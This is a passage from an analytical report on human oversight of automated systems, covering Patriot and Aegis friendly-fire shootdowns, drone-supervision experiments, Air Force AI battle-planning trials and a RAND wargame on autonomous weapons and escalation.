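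Grantham-Philips and colleagues report different explanations for the other failures. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said that AI and agents had not caused the outage. JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Apple an internal update. The government said there was no sign that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them. Senator Mark Warner thought there was good reason to see the outages as unintended consequences of efforts to make systems safer. Former security officials also warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can raise the risk of downtime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*).

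None of these statements shows that a person failed to approve a change, or that closer review would have caught the faults. Microsoft's defect had gone unnoticed for months, so someone taking a quick look before installation might have missed it.

Waiting to test a patch is also dangerous. Once someone publishes a working exploit for a flaw, attackers can copy it. CrowdStrike reported in August 2026 that 88% of the attacks it saw on such flaws came within 48 hours of the exploit's publication. Kutscher estimates that attackers in 2025 began using a flaw an average of seven days before a patch existed.

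Whether to test a patch before installing it depends on how exposed the system is. Suppose a patch has a 2% chance of causing a failure that costs $500,000, and a day of testing would catch half of these failures. Testing saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × $500,000 = $5,000. If an attack would cost $10 million and has a 0.1% chance of happening during that day, waiting costs an average of $10,000, so the company should install the patch immediately. If the chance is 0.01%, waiting costs an average of $1,000 and testing is worthwhile. The same company could therefore reasonably patch its public website immediately but test for a day before patching an internal system that few outsiders can reach.

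## Air defence missiles: Patriot and Aegis

A missile flying just above the waves can leave a warship's crew less than a minute to decide whether to fire. Sailors may die if the crew wrongly holds fire, but firing by mistake may kill airline passengers or the crew of a friendly jet.

Armed forces therefore began letting machines fire by themselves long before modern AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx gun, the US Navy's Aegis combat system and the US Army's Patriot missile system among weapons that have had autonomous functions for decades. Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles in the 1970s, needed human permission to start, but its computer then controlled most of the battle.

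### How many seconds the crew has

A ship's radar can't detect a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. The missile appears at a distance of roughly 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height) kilometres, with both heights in metres. For a radar 16 metres above the sea and a missile at 4 metres, that is 4.12 × (4 + 2), or about 25 km.

Suppose the crew wants to destroy the missile at least 5 km from the ship. The radar and computer take 10 seconds to confirm a detection, and the ship's own missile takes another 10 seconds to fly 5 km.

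| | Missile at 300 metres a second | Missile at 700 metres a second |
|---|---|---|
| Time to get from 25 km away to 5 km | 67 seconds | 29 seconds |
| Radar and computer | −10 seconds | −10 seconds |
| Flight of the ship's missile | −10 seconds | −10 seconds |
| Left for the crew to decide | 47 seconds | 9 seconds |

An officer might be able to approve one shot in 47 seconds. If four of the slower missiles arrive together, the officer has about 12 seconds for each. Four of the faster ones leave about two seconds each, which is too little time for a meaningful approval or veto.

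A radar on an aircraft gives people much more time. At a height of 7 km, its range by the same formula is about 350 km, which gives 19 minutes' warning of the slower missile. A navy can therefore sometimes keep people in the decision by detecting missiles earlier.

### What the crew does in each mode

Patriot and Aegis track objects by radar, help identify them and guide missiles towards them. They also use Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), which sends a radio signal to an aircraft and waits for a coded reply. A missing reply may mean that the aircraft is an enemy or that its equipment is broken.

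Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for the Georgetown research centre CSET, set out the two systems' modes side by side. They are very similar:

| Task | Patriot | Aegis | The crew's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying by hand | Manual identification | Manual identification | Decide what each object is |
| Identifying automatically | Automatic identification mode | Several rules that the crew can switch on separately | Notice wrong labels |
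| Firing with approval | Semi-automatic mode | "Auto SM" | Order each launch |
| Firing subject to a veto | Automatic mode | "Auto-Special" | Stop a launch that looks wrong |

One Aegis rule removes objects from the display if they look like clutter, such as bad weather. Even a crew that approves every shot may therefore not see everything the radar detected.

Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few ways for the crew to adjust what the computer is doing, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, a US Army psychologist, began studying the system in the late 1970s and later led the Army's research into why Patriot crews had shot down friendly aircraft.

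### How the Army came to rely on automatic mode

Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, which was meant to fight at the edge of space during a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, where friendly and civilian aircraft also fly. Early studies by Hawley and others suggested that the mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and in its first guidance the Army told crews not to use it.

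That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. People could not work through the steps of an interception fast enough, so crews switched to automatic mode. According to Hawley, Patriot's apparent success made the Army overconfident, and it then reduced its crews' training and experience. His 1992 paper warning about this had no effect. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002, official guidance made automatic mode the default.

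The Army already had evidence that the machine could fail. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes how a Patriot computer in the Gulf War tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran without a restart. Specialists had written a fix but gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would leave the computer running that long.

### The Tornado, March 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for ballistic missiles. A symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, got no reply and fired. The object was a British Tornado descending towards its base, and both airmen died.

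*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found several causes. Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles partly by how they flew. Its criteria were set to cover such missiles worldwide, rather than only those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's IFF equipment also had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't display.

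All coalition aircraft also used a simpler IFF code, but this battery didn't have the codes loaded. Much of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about what else was flying nearby. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the machine was operating without human control.

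The crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have changed the Tornado's label as the jet's path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that American investigators found the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense".

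Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* gives too little weight to the minute the crew had when it argues that automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the accident, although other safeguards might have prevented it. The British account says people launched the missile, and Kahn and colleagues report that a person confirmed the target in some of the 2003 incidents. Requiring a person's approval can't have helped much if the Army had taught that person to approve.

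### The F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, Patriot detected what seemed to be a ballistic missile over Iraq. An officer at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But a battery in automatic mode fires as soon as it has a target and a ready launcher. The officer either didn't know that the batteries were in that mode or forgot under pressure. The Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

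The commanders had improvised an approval step, but the same order could mean "get ready" or "fire". A check like this is of little use unless the person knows which decision they are making.

According to official findings described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), by contrast, two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and the centre ordered the launch. Hawley believes that radar interference created a false track, and that the interceptor's own seeker then found the jet because there was no missile to find. In both accounts, the system and its crews had the wrong target, but the accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire.

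The official version is also an example of how several checks can fail together. The second battery seemed to confirm the first one's report, which made everyone more confident. But both batteries used the same kind of equipment, so the second report was weaker evidence than it appeared. The radiologists who counted the same shadow twice made a similar mistake.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

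The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, certainly or probably stopped every one, and none caused damage. The system's largely automatic operation did what the Army had wanted it to do.

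However, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. With about 60 Patriot units operating, there were millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft as an enemy. Even an error rate of one in a million would produce about two errors in two million observations.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counted 11 engagements by American units, two of them (18%) against friendly aircraft. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 2% to 52%.

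The same machine would look much better in a war with many enemy missiles and few friendly flights. Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is one in 20,500. If an enemy fired 100 missiles while friendly aircraft made only 1,000 flights, that error rate would give about a 5% chance of a mistaken shooting. The Defense Science Board similarly wrote that Patriot's automatic design suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq.

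Some of its remedies didn't depend on a person making a better decision in seconds. It recommended that the military repair the encrypted IFF system, which had also performed badly in exercises, and give returning aircraft safe corridors. A corridor is a limit set in advance, so it protects a plane even when the missile crew is tired or the computer has mislabelled the plane.

### Why the crew's watching was not supervision

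In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thought this was close to impossible. Bainbridge's point about tired watchers applied to Patriot crews, who also needed time to work out what was happening before they could step in.

The law required "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. Hawley complains that officials thought little more than a "warm body" at the controls was enough to meet the requirement. In his view, giving an automated system to a badly trained crew makes the system fully automatic in practice. Such a crew's chance of catching an error, c in the break-even rule, would be close to zero.

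The Army had made it harder for crews to catch errors. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes mislabelled aircraft, but Hawley found that operators weren't taught this in training. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in important positions, and its training emphasised routine drills over judgment. The Army's own board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened.

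Hawley's evidence comes from two accidents and long experience, not from a trial of different crews or modes. He had also been warning about such accidents for years, so he might have been quick to see them as proof. But he had put his warning in writing 11 years beforehand, and one of the Army's lead investigators told him he had predicted everything that happened. Hawley says researchers can predict the kinds of errors people will make with automation much better than how many they will make, or when.

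He doesn't want people to approve every shot. He argues that operators who trust the machine too little and hold it back are also dangerous when many ballistic missiles arrive at once.

### What the Army changed

The most immediate change came after the second shooting, when the Air Force imposed very heavy oversight. Patriot units could no longer fire, even in self-defence, unless Air Force controllers approved. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for controllers to approve a shot in time, so Hawley writes that the decision in effect removed Patriot from combat. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so nobody found out what harm the delay would have done. The Air Force still held firing authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

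The Army's later changes were more measured. It added oversight to the chain of firing decisions and developed new software to correct problems found in the war. It also trained crews on incidents like those of 2003 and taught them to question the computer's labels. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army accepted that Patriot can be wrong.

The Army had given people more authority over the machine, but he found that it had not made training much longer, and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became expert. In tests of new software, crews continued to make mistakes like those of 2003, particularly in situations they hadn't practised.

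### USS Vincennes, 1988

People had already made a far deadlier mistake with Aegis on 3 July 1988, when the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The crew was fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had received warnings of a possible attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, USS Stark, a year earlier.

According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis worked correctly and its data showed a civilian aircraft climbing. The crew, however, reported a military aircraft descending towards them. An analyst named Wills told the American Homefront Project (2025) that the people at the display thought they were seeing an F-14 fighter on an attack run.

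The break-even rule assumes that a machine proposes an action and a person may catch its mistake. On the Vincennes, the mistake began with people, and the captain's approval could not catch it because he relied on what the same crew told him. A useful check would have been a computer warning that the aircraft was climbing when someone reported that it was descending.

The system's data were right, but its design may have contributed to the accident too. *Machine Failing* uses Vincennes as one of its cases for the theory that such accidents arise when software developers have too little contact with the people who will use their work. The displays on Vincennes didn't directly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so sailors had to compare one altitude reading with the next, which is much harder in a battle than in an office.

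### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet, but its two crew members ejected and survived. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind another jet. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships there.

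Gettysburg's Aegis was among the most modern in service, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. But Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes weeks of trouble with two systems that supplied its information, IFF (identification friend or foe) and Link 16. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and the system listed the two jets as "unknown".

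The crew lacked other information too. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. The radar plane overhead could have given the crew more warning and a better picture, but it had radar problems. The sailors on duty didn't know that IFF wasn't working, so they had no reason to discount a missing reply. Gettysburg had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had taken no part in planning that day's mission.

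Investigators still blamed the captain most. They found his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given everything the crew could have known, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning people on the cruiser didn't challenge the mistake strongly enough.

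But investigators also criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. On the Gettysburg, a person decided to fire based on bad data that the crew hadn't questioned, whereas people on the Vincennes misread good data. Aegis might well have made the same mistake as the Gettysburg crew if it had been firing by itself with the same information.

Stopping the shooting was also difficult. A voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the watch didn't order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The ship had launched both missiles within about a minute, so an order that late could only have protected the next aircraft. The crew had targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it.

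### Testing the comparison between the Army and the Navy

Kahn and colleagues use Patriot and Aegis to argue that organisations can run similar machines in very different ways. They describe the Army as biased towards the system, because it made automatic mode the default and trained crews to trust it. They describe the Navy as biased towards the human, because several sailors help to identify each aircraft even when Aegis could do it alone, and a 1991 training manual warned that IFF (identification friend or foe) might not be working. Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach prevents every accident.

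That conclusion is sound, but the contrast between Patriot and Aegis is weaker than it looks. The same Navy manual told sailors that if time was short and they got no correct IFF reply, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor who followed that rule would have fired on the Tornado, just as the Patriot crew did. The Gettysburg shooting, a month after CSET published the report, also involved too much trust in equipment on a Navy ship.

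| Shooting | What the system indicated | Who decided to fire | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing civilian aircraft | The captain | Nearly 300 |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | The crew | 2 |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile | Accounts differ | 1 |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | An unknown aircraft | The captain | 0 |

The death tolls are weak evidence of which approach is safer, because they depend mostly on whether the target was an airliner or a jet with ejection seats. Four shootings, two by each service, are also too few to compare rates. Even if both services had the same number of chances to make such a mistake, these counts would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with one service being 14 times as prone to it as the other.

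The Patriot and Aegis crews also faced different conditions, so comparing their results isn't a fair test of oversight. In 2003 Patriot's main task was to stop ballistic missiles, which leave very little time to respond, in a sky full of friendly aircraft. Vincennes was in a battle with boats near a civilian air route, and Gettysburg faced drones and cruise missiles. A fair test would put similar crews in a simulator with the same mix of targets and change only whether the system needed their approval to fire.

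### The Red Sea and the changes since

The fighting in the Red Sea has given the Navy far more experience with Aegis than it had in 1988. The Houthis tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times between October 2023 and the Gettysburg shooting, according to Air Force Times. A Navy officer quoted by The War Zone said that more than 30 Navy warships had taken part.

Some of these encounters left very little time to respond. In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a cruise missile that had come within about a mile of the ship, or about five seconds' flight at 300 metres a second.

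The one mistaken attack on friendly jets during more than 200 attempted Houthi attacks can't be compared directly with Patriot's two in 11, because the figures count different things. An attempted attack may involve several missiles or none that a ship needs to shoot at. These totals also don't separate shots that sailors ordered from any that Aegis fired by itself, so they can't show which mode worked better.

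Since the Gettysburg shooting, the Navy has found that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, spent more than $55 million on correcting faults in Aegis, and begun 15 training initiatives. The corrections and training should improve the information that crews receive and how well they use it, but they don't obviously give Aegis more or less authority to fire. Improving the information was probably the right priority for Gettysburg, since both a person and a machine would have struggled with what was on its screens.

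Forces were still shooting down friendly aircraft by mistake in 2026, and people can do this without an automatic missile system. Toropin reported in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) that an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 on 4 December, during a period of Iranian drone and missile attacks. In March, three American F-15Es were lost over Kuwait. Toropin attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, but people familiar with the initial reports blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026).

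Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that once a military has fielded a weapon, the conditions for overseeing it are largely fixed. It wants officials to certify new systems before awarding the contract, so that they know where each one is likely to fail. Patriot's history partly supports this. Its crews couldn't adjust the all-or-nothing automatic mode during a battle, and they had no say in the criteria, which were broad enough to match a Tornado. But the Army changed Patriot's software and training two decades after introducing it. Many of the faults also appeared only in war, so officials would need to repeat the certification whenever the system is given a new role.

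## Military trials: drone operators, battle planners and a crisis wargame

Simulators allow a fairer test of oversight than real battles because researchers can give every operator the same kind of mission and change one thing at a time. Military researchers have used them to study people who run several drones at once. These experiments come closer than most to varying oversight deliberately, but they usually vary how often a person steps in rather than whether the machine needs permission to act.

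### How many vehicles one person can run

Armed forces have often used several people to operate one drone, and would like one person to operate several. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a formula for how many robots a person can manage, which they call fan-out:

vehicles per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle keeps working acceptably when nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to set it going again. If a drone can fly safely for 9 minutes after 1 minute of attention, one operator can run 9/1 + 1 = 10 drones, giving each a minute in turn and returning to the first just as it needs help.

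Heavy oversight lowers this number by shortening the neglect time. If the same drone has to stop for approval every 3 minutes, the operator can run only four drones. If it needs constant steering, the neglect time is zero and the operator can run only one.

Even without approvals, ten drones is the most an operator can handle. That number leaves the operator no spare time, and drones don't need attention at regular intervals. When two need it at once, one has to wait. Olsen and Goodrich add that the operator has to remember what every robot is doing, so interaction time grows with the size of the group. If it grew from 1 minute to 1.5, the maximum would fall from ten drones to seven. Extra robots also don't help if they block each other's way, or if there are only two targets to reach.

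An operator who distrusts a robot will step in before it needs help, which can make light oversight much heavier without any change in the rules. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) therefore separate how long a robot can manage by itself from how long a person thinks it can. If a drone is safe for 9 minutes but its operator checks on it after 4, the operator can run five drones rather than ten.

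### Operators who schedule several drones

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested what happens when a machine prompts its operator for approval more or less often. In their simulation, one operator supervised two unarmed drones, an armed drone and an unmanned boat. The vehicles searched for hidden moving targets, tracked those they found and destroyed the hostile ones. They divided the tasks among themselves and planned their own routes. The operator decided which tasks belonged in the plan, identified targets and approved every missile launch.

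Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, found that rapid replanning could overload operators of unmanned vehicles and make the whole system perform worse. In their experiment, a planning program could produce a new plan about every ten seconds, but the vehicles kept following the old one until the operator approved a change. The researchers held back new plans so that the program prompted the operator every 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

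Only 9 of the 31 operators followed the instruction to look at a new plan whenever the program offered one. They did better than the other 22, who ignored some or all of the prompts. The nine played more video games than average and had no military experience.

In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues then compared the nine with an operator ordered to accept every plan. The nine changed about 30% of the plans. They could also send vehicles to search places they thought the program was neglecting, which the other operator never did.

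| Measure | The nine operators compared with the obedient one |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, no clear difference at 120 |
| Targets found | Over 20% more at every setting, and up to 50% more |
| Time spent tracking targets | No measurable difference |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No difference |

The obedient operator took about half a second to accept each plan, so the comparison is close to one between active human judgment and a machine that adopts its own plans. People helped with searching because the program could calculate routes only a few steps ahead, while a person could see on the map that no vehicle had visited a distant corner. They added nothing to tracking, which depended on fast, exact calculation.

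The comparison favored the people, though, because it used only the best third of the operators. A commander who had to employ all 31 would gain less. Cummings and colleagues note that operators who refuse to work with the planner can make the system worse. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of rejecting bad plans from that of suggesting new searches. The online workers who helped a bug-hunting machine also contributed ideas, but they didn't approve anything.

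The nine were busy 44% of the time on average. Earlier research found that performance can drop sharply once operators are busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, someone whose drones each take up a tenth of their attention should run at most seven.

A second experiment, reported in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), let 29 operators choose how often the program prompted them. Each 15-minute mission started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, and the operators could then set any interval from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off.

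Operators found the fewest targets, and tracked them for the least time, when the mission began with prompts every 30 seconds. They did better on both measures when it began with prompts every 45 or 120 seconds, and they destroyed the most hostile targets when it began at the 45-second interval. Frequent prompts might hurt performance by taking up operators' time. If an operator spent 15 seconds on each plan, prompts every 30 seconds would use up half the mission, and prompts every 120 seconds about an eighth.

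However, that may not be what happened, because operators opened the planning screen about equally often whichever setting they started with, and their overall workload didn't differ either. The prompts may instead have done the harm by interrupting operators while they identified targets, though the experiment didn't test this.

The starting setting also influenced what people chose. The median operator's average setting was 30 seconds in missions that began at 30, and 93 seconds in missions that began at 120. Clare and colleagues suggest that operators were too bored to wait the full two minutes. A manager or software designer who chooses the default may therefore determine how heavy the oversight is, even if operators are free to change it.

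The US Office of Naval Research and the aircraft company Aurora Flight Sciences funded this work. Both had an interest in the planner's success, but the finding that at least a third of operators ignored its prompts reflects poorly on it. A bigger limitation is that the missions were short and mistaken missile launches harmed no one. The results are therefore better evidence of how attention affects searching than of whether people should approve missile launches.

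### Commands that come too early

A robot swarm can do better for a while when its operator leaves it alone, whereas the fan-out formula assumes that a robot does worse the longer a person ignores it. The swarm's members follow simple local rules, such as staying near their neighbours and matching their direction, so the group needs time to settle after each command. A second command before it settles can disturb the group or split it. Robotics researchers call the benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence".

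Suppose 20 robots are gathering into a group, and only 12 are close enough to receive an order to turn. If the operator gives it now, 12 turn and eight carry on, and the swarm takes 60 seconds to reunite. If the operator waits 20 seconds until all 20 are in range, they turn together and the swarm is ready 40 seconds sooner.

The operator in this example made the right decision instantly, but intervened at a harmful moment. The break-even rule for reviews leaves out this kind of harm, which is a reason for even an expert to avoid intervening often. But waiting is wise only if the swarm is settling into something useful. An operator who sees it drifting towards a power line should interrupt at once.

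### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA tested large swarms outdoors in its OFFSET programme. In the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, small drones and ground robots searched a mock town for printed tags that stood for hostile fighters, bombs and civilians. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can.

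The commander sat out of sight of the swarm and used a virtual reality headset. Adams told Oregon State University that the commander selected a play and adjusted it, like a quarterback in American football. For example, the commander might order a search of the outside of a building. Software could choose suitable vehicles nearby, which then planned their own routes and tried to clear any blockages. This is light oversight, because the commander assigned tasks without approving each movement.

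On most of the main days, one commander had between 81 and 93 real vehicles, plus at least 30 simulated ones on the same display. The largest number of real vehicles was 140, but two commanders shared that shift. One person could therefore direct about a hundred robots, but needed other people to set them out, change their batteries and watch for danger. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) reports that a second team used the same exercise to test whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

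Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds, using measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. They counted estimates above 60 on a scale of 0 to 100 as overload. About 3% of the usable estimates (377 of 12,181) were above 60.

The worst day was 16 November, when important visitors came to watch. Commanders usually let the vehicles take off, plan their routes and clear blockages before stepping in. This time the commander wanted to spread the swarm across the town quickly and began giving new orders sooner. About one in six estimates showed overload during the visitors' 35 minutes, compared with about one in 20 during the rest of the shift.

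That fits the idea that impatience makes a swarm harder to run, but the commander also had an audience and had been told to launch every vehicle at once. Nobody repeated the launch with a more patient commander, so the exercise shows that the commander was working harder, but not whether the commander's early orders helped or harmed the swarm.

The 12,181 workload measurements are also limited evidence because they all come from two people. Both had helped develop the system since 2017 and used its controls for several hours a week, so a new soldier might cope much less well. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an existing model to estimate the visual part of the workload, which one commander considered the biggest part.

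Mistakes also had minor consequences. A robot that went too near a hostile tag had to stop its task until a medic "revived" it, and no robot could hurt a civilian by misreading a tag. The commander could ignore most of what a hundred robots were doing, which shows that light oversight is workable for searching. Choosing whom to shoot would need much more attention per robot, so by the fan-out formula a commander could oversee fewer of them.

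### AI tools that write battle plans

The US Air Force has tested AI on slower decisions that normally take officers several minutes. Its DASH trials (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) bring software developers and battle managers together for about two weeks. According to Executive Gov, the officers first work through a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. The officers therefore get some practice before they try the AI.

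In DASH 2, held in summer 2025, six industry teams and one military team built tools to choose a weapon for each target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that the tools answered in under ten seconds and were about as accurate as people. According to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*, Major General Robert Claude said that staff took about 16 minutes to produce three plans, while the AI took about eight seconds to produce ten. But he said the AI's plans were not necessarily fully workable.

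The claim in Breaking Defense (2025) that AI was about 400 times faster is based on the staff taking 320 seconds per plan and the AI 0.8. Claude's warning and the official accuracy figure can both be right if the officers' plans had faults too. In one case, only 70% of the AI's recommendations were valid, although the department said a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* described some of the options as nonsensical.

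DASH 3, in September 2025, used a more complicated scenario involving several services. The Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the main results.

| Trial | Who made the plans | Time | Share judged workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2 | Officers | About 16 minutes for three plans | Similar to the AI |
| DASH 2 | AI tools | About 8 seconds for ten plans | 70% in one case |
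| DASH 3 | Officers | About 19 minutes | 48% |
| DASH 3 | AI tools | Under a minute | 97% for the best tool |

The DASH 3 figures compare the best machine with typical people. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) notes that the result was for the best of several tools, in a scenario that Air Force training doesn't usually cover. Picking the best tool after seeing the results makes it look better than it is. If five equally good tools each had a 90% chance of getting a plan right, and each made 30 plans, the best one would score about 96% by luck alone. But that effect is too small to explain a gap of 97% to 48%.

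It also matters who judged whether the plans were workable, and the Department of War doesn't say who did this for DASH 2. It says the 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on the operators, but the wing is part of the Air Force Research Laboratory and was a partner in the trial, so it wasn't independent.

The Air Force wants to buy such tools, and the companies want to sell them. After a 2026 trial that combined several of them, the Space Force promoted the software as "directly translatable" to the other services (DefenseScoop, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). The July 2026 DASH put a member of the Space Force in charge of a joint crew. One of its aims was to test a faster way of buying software, according to Edwards's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (2026). Much of the evidence comes from press releases, such as *DAF accelerates joint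 C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley), which a military public affairs office wrote.

These figures show that AI can now draft plans much faster than officers can, but they don't compare approval with a veto, so they don't show how closely an officer should check the drafts. Breaking Defense reported that Claude expected people would need to keep checking the AI's plans for some time.

An officer could check each final plan within the time that AI saves. If the AI takes one minute and the officer's check takes five, the team needs six minutes instead of 19. It would still lose to an enemy who skipped the check if only speed mattered. An officer couldn't check every option, though. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At one minute per solution, checking one company's solutions would take an officer more than 100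 hours, so software has to discard nearly all of them first, as it does with security alerts.

Whether the officer's five-minute check is worthwhile depends on how well the officer judges plans. Suppose 3% of the AI's plans are bad, and the officer catches half of those but also rejects 5% of the good ones. Out of 100 plans, the officer stops 1.5 bad ones and rejects about 4.9 good ones. Even ignoring the delay, the check helps only if a bad plan does more than about three times as much harm as a good plan does good. A plan that sends aircraft out without enough fuel might easily do that much harm.

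But officers whose own plans work only 48% of the time may not be good at spotting the AI's few bad plans. In the laboratory, people who were worse than the AI at a task tended to make its results worse when they had the final say. Still, checking a plan may be easier than writing one, especially for simple questions like fuel. An Air Force trial could settle this by giving officers AI plans with known faults and counting how many they catch.

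### Dogfights between pilots and AI

In 2020, an AI pilot beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none in a simulator at the end of DARPA's AlphaDogfight contest. The AI had exact information about its opponent's position, which a real aircraft wouldn't have. DARPA and the Air Force later put AI in control of a modified F-16, the X-62A, and in 2023 flew it in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that AI systems now routinely fly such fights at close range.

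These events compare a pilot with a machine, so they don't show whether close supervision makes a machine perform worse. They suggest that nobody could usefully approve each turn in a dogfight. The safety pilots had a veto over the flying, but neither aircraft was firing live weapons, so the flights don't show who should decide to shoot.

### A wargame in which machines could escalate

Faster planning or better piloting may win a battle but also make war more likely. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, used a wargame to examine this danger. Players acted as governments and commanders in a future crisis that set China against the United States and its allies. All of them had large numbers of autonomous weapons.

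Players could choose how much freedom to give their machines, and they switched to more autonomous modes to show the other side that they were serious, much as they might move troops to a border. In these modes, the machines could use force before their commanders had considered a new situation. Wong and colleagues report that the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation.

A government might set a ship on Monday to fire automatically at any missile launch it detects, to discourage an attack. If a third country tests a missile nearby on Tuesday, the ship will fire. The government might have preferred to wait, but it chose the setting with a different opponent in mind. Requiring approval before firing would give it another chance to decide, as would a narrower advance limit, such as a rule that the ship may fire only at missiles coming towards it.

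The wargame supports Horowitz's concern that speed can help each side and still leave both worse off. It also suggests that a government might reduce its own oversight to look threatening, even if it expects its machines to make worse decisions.

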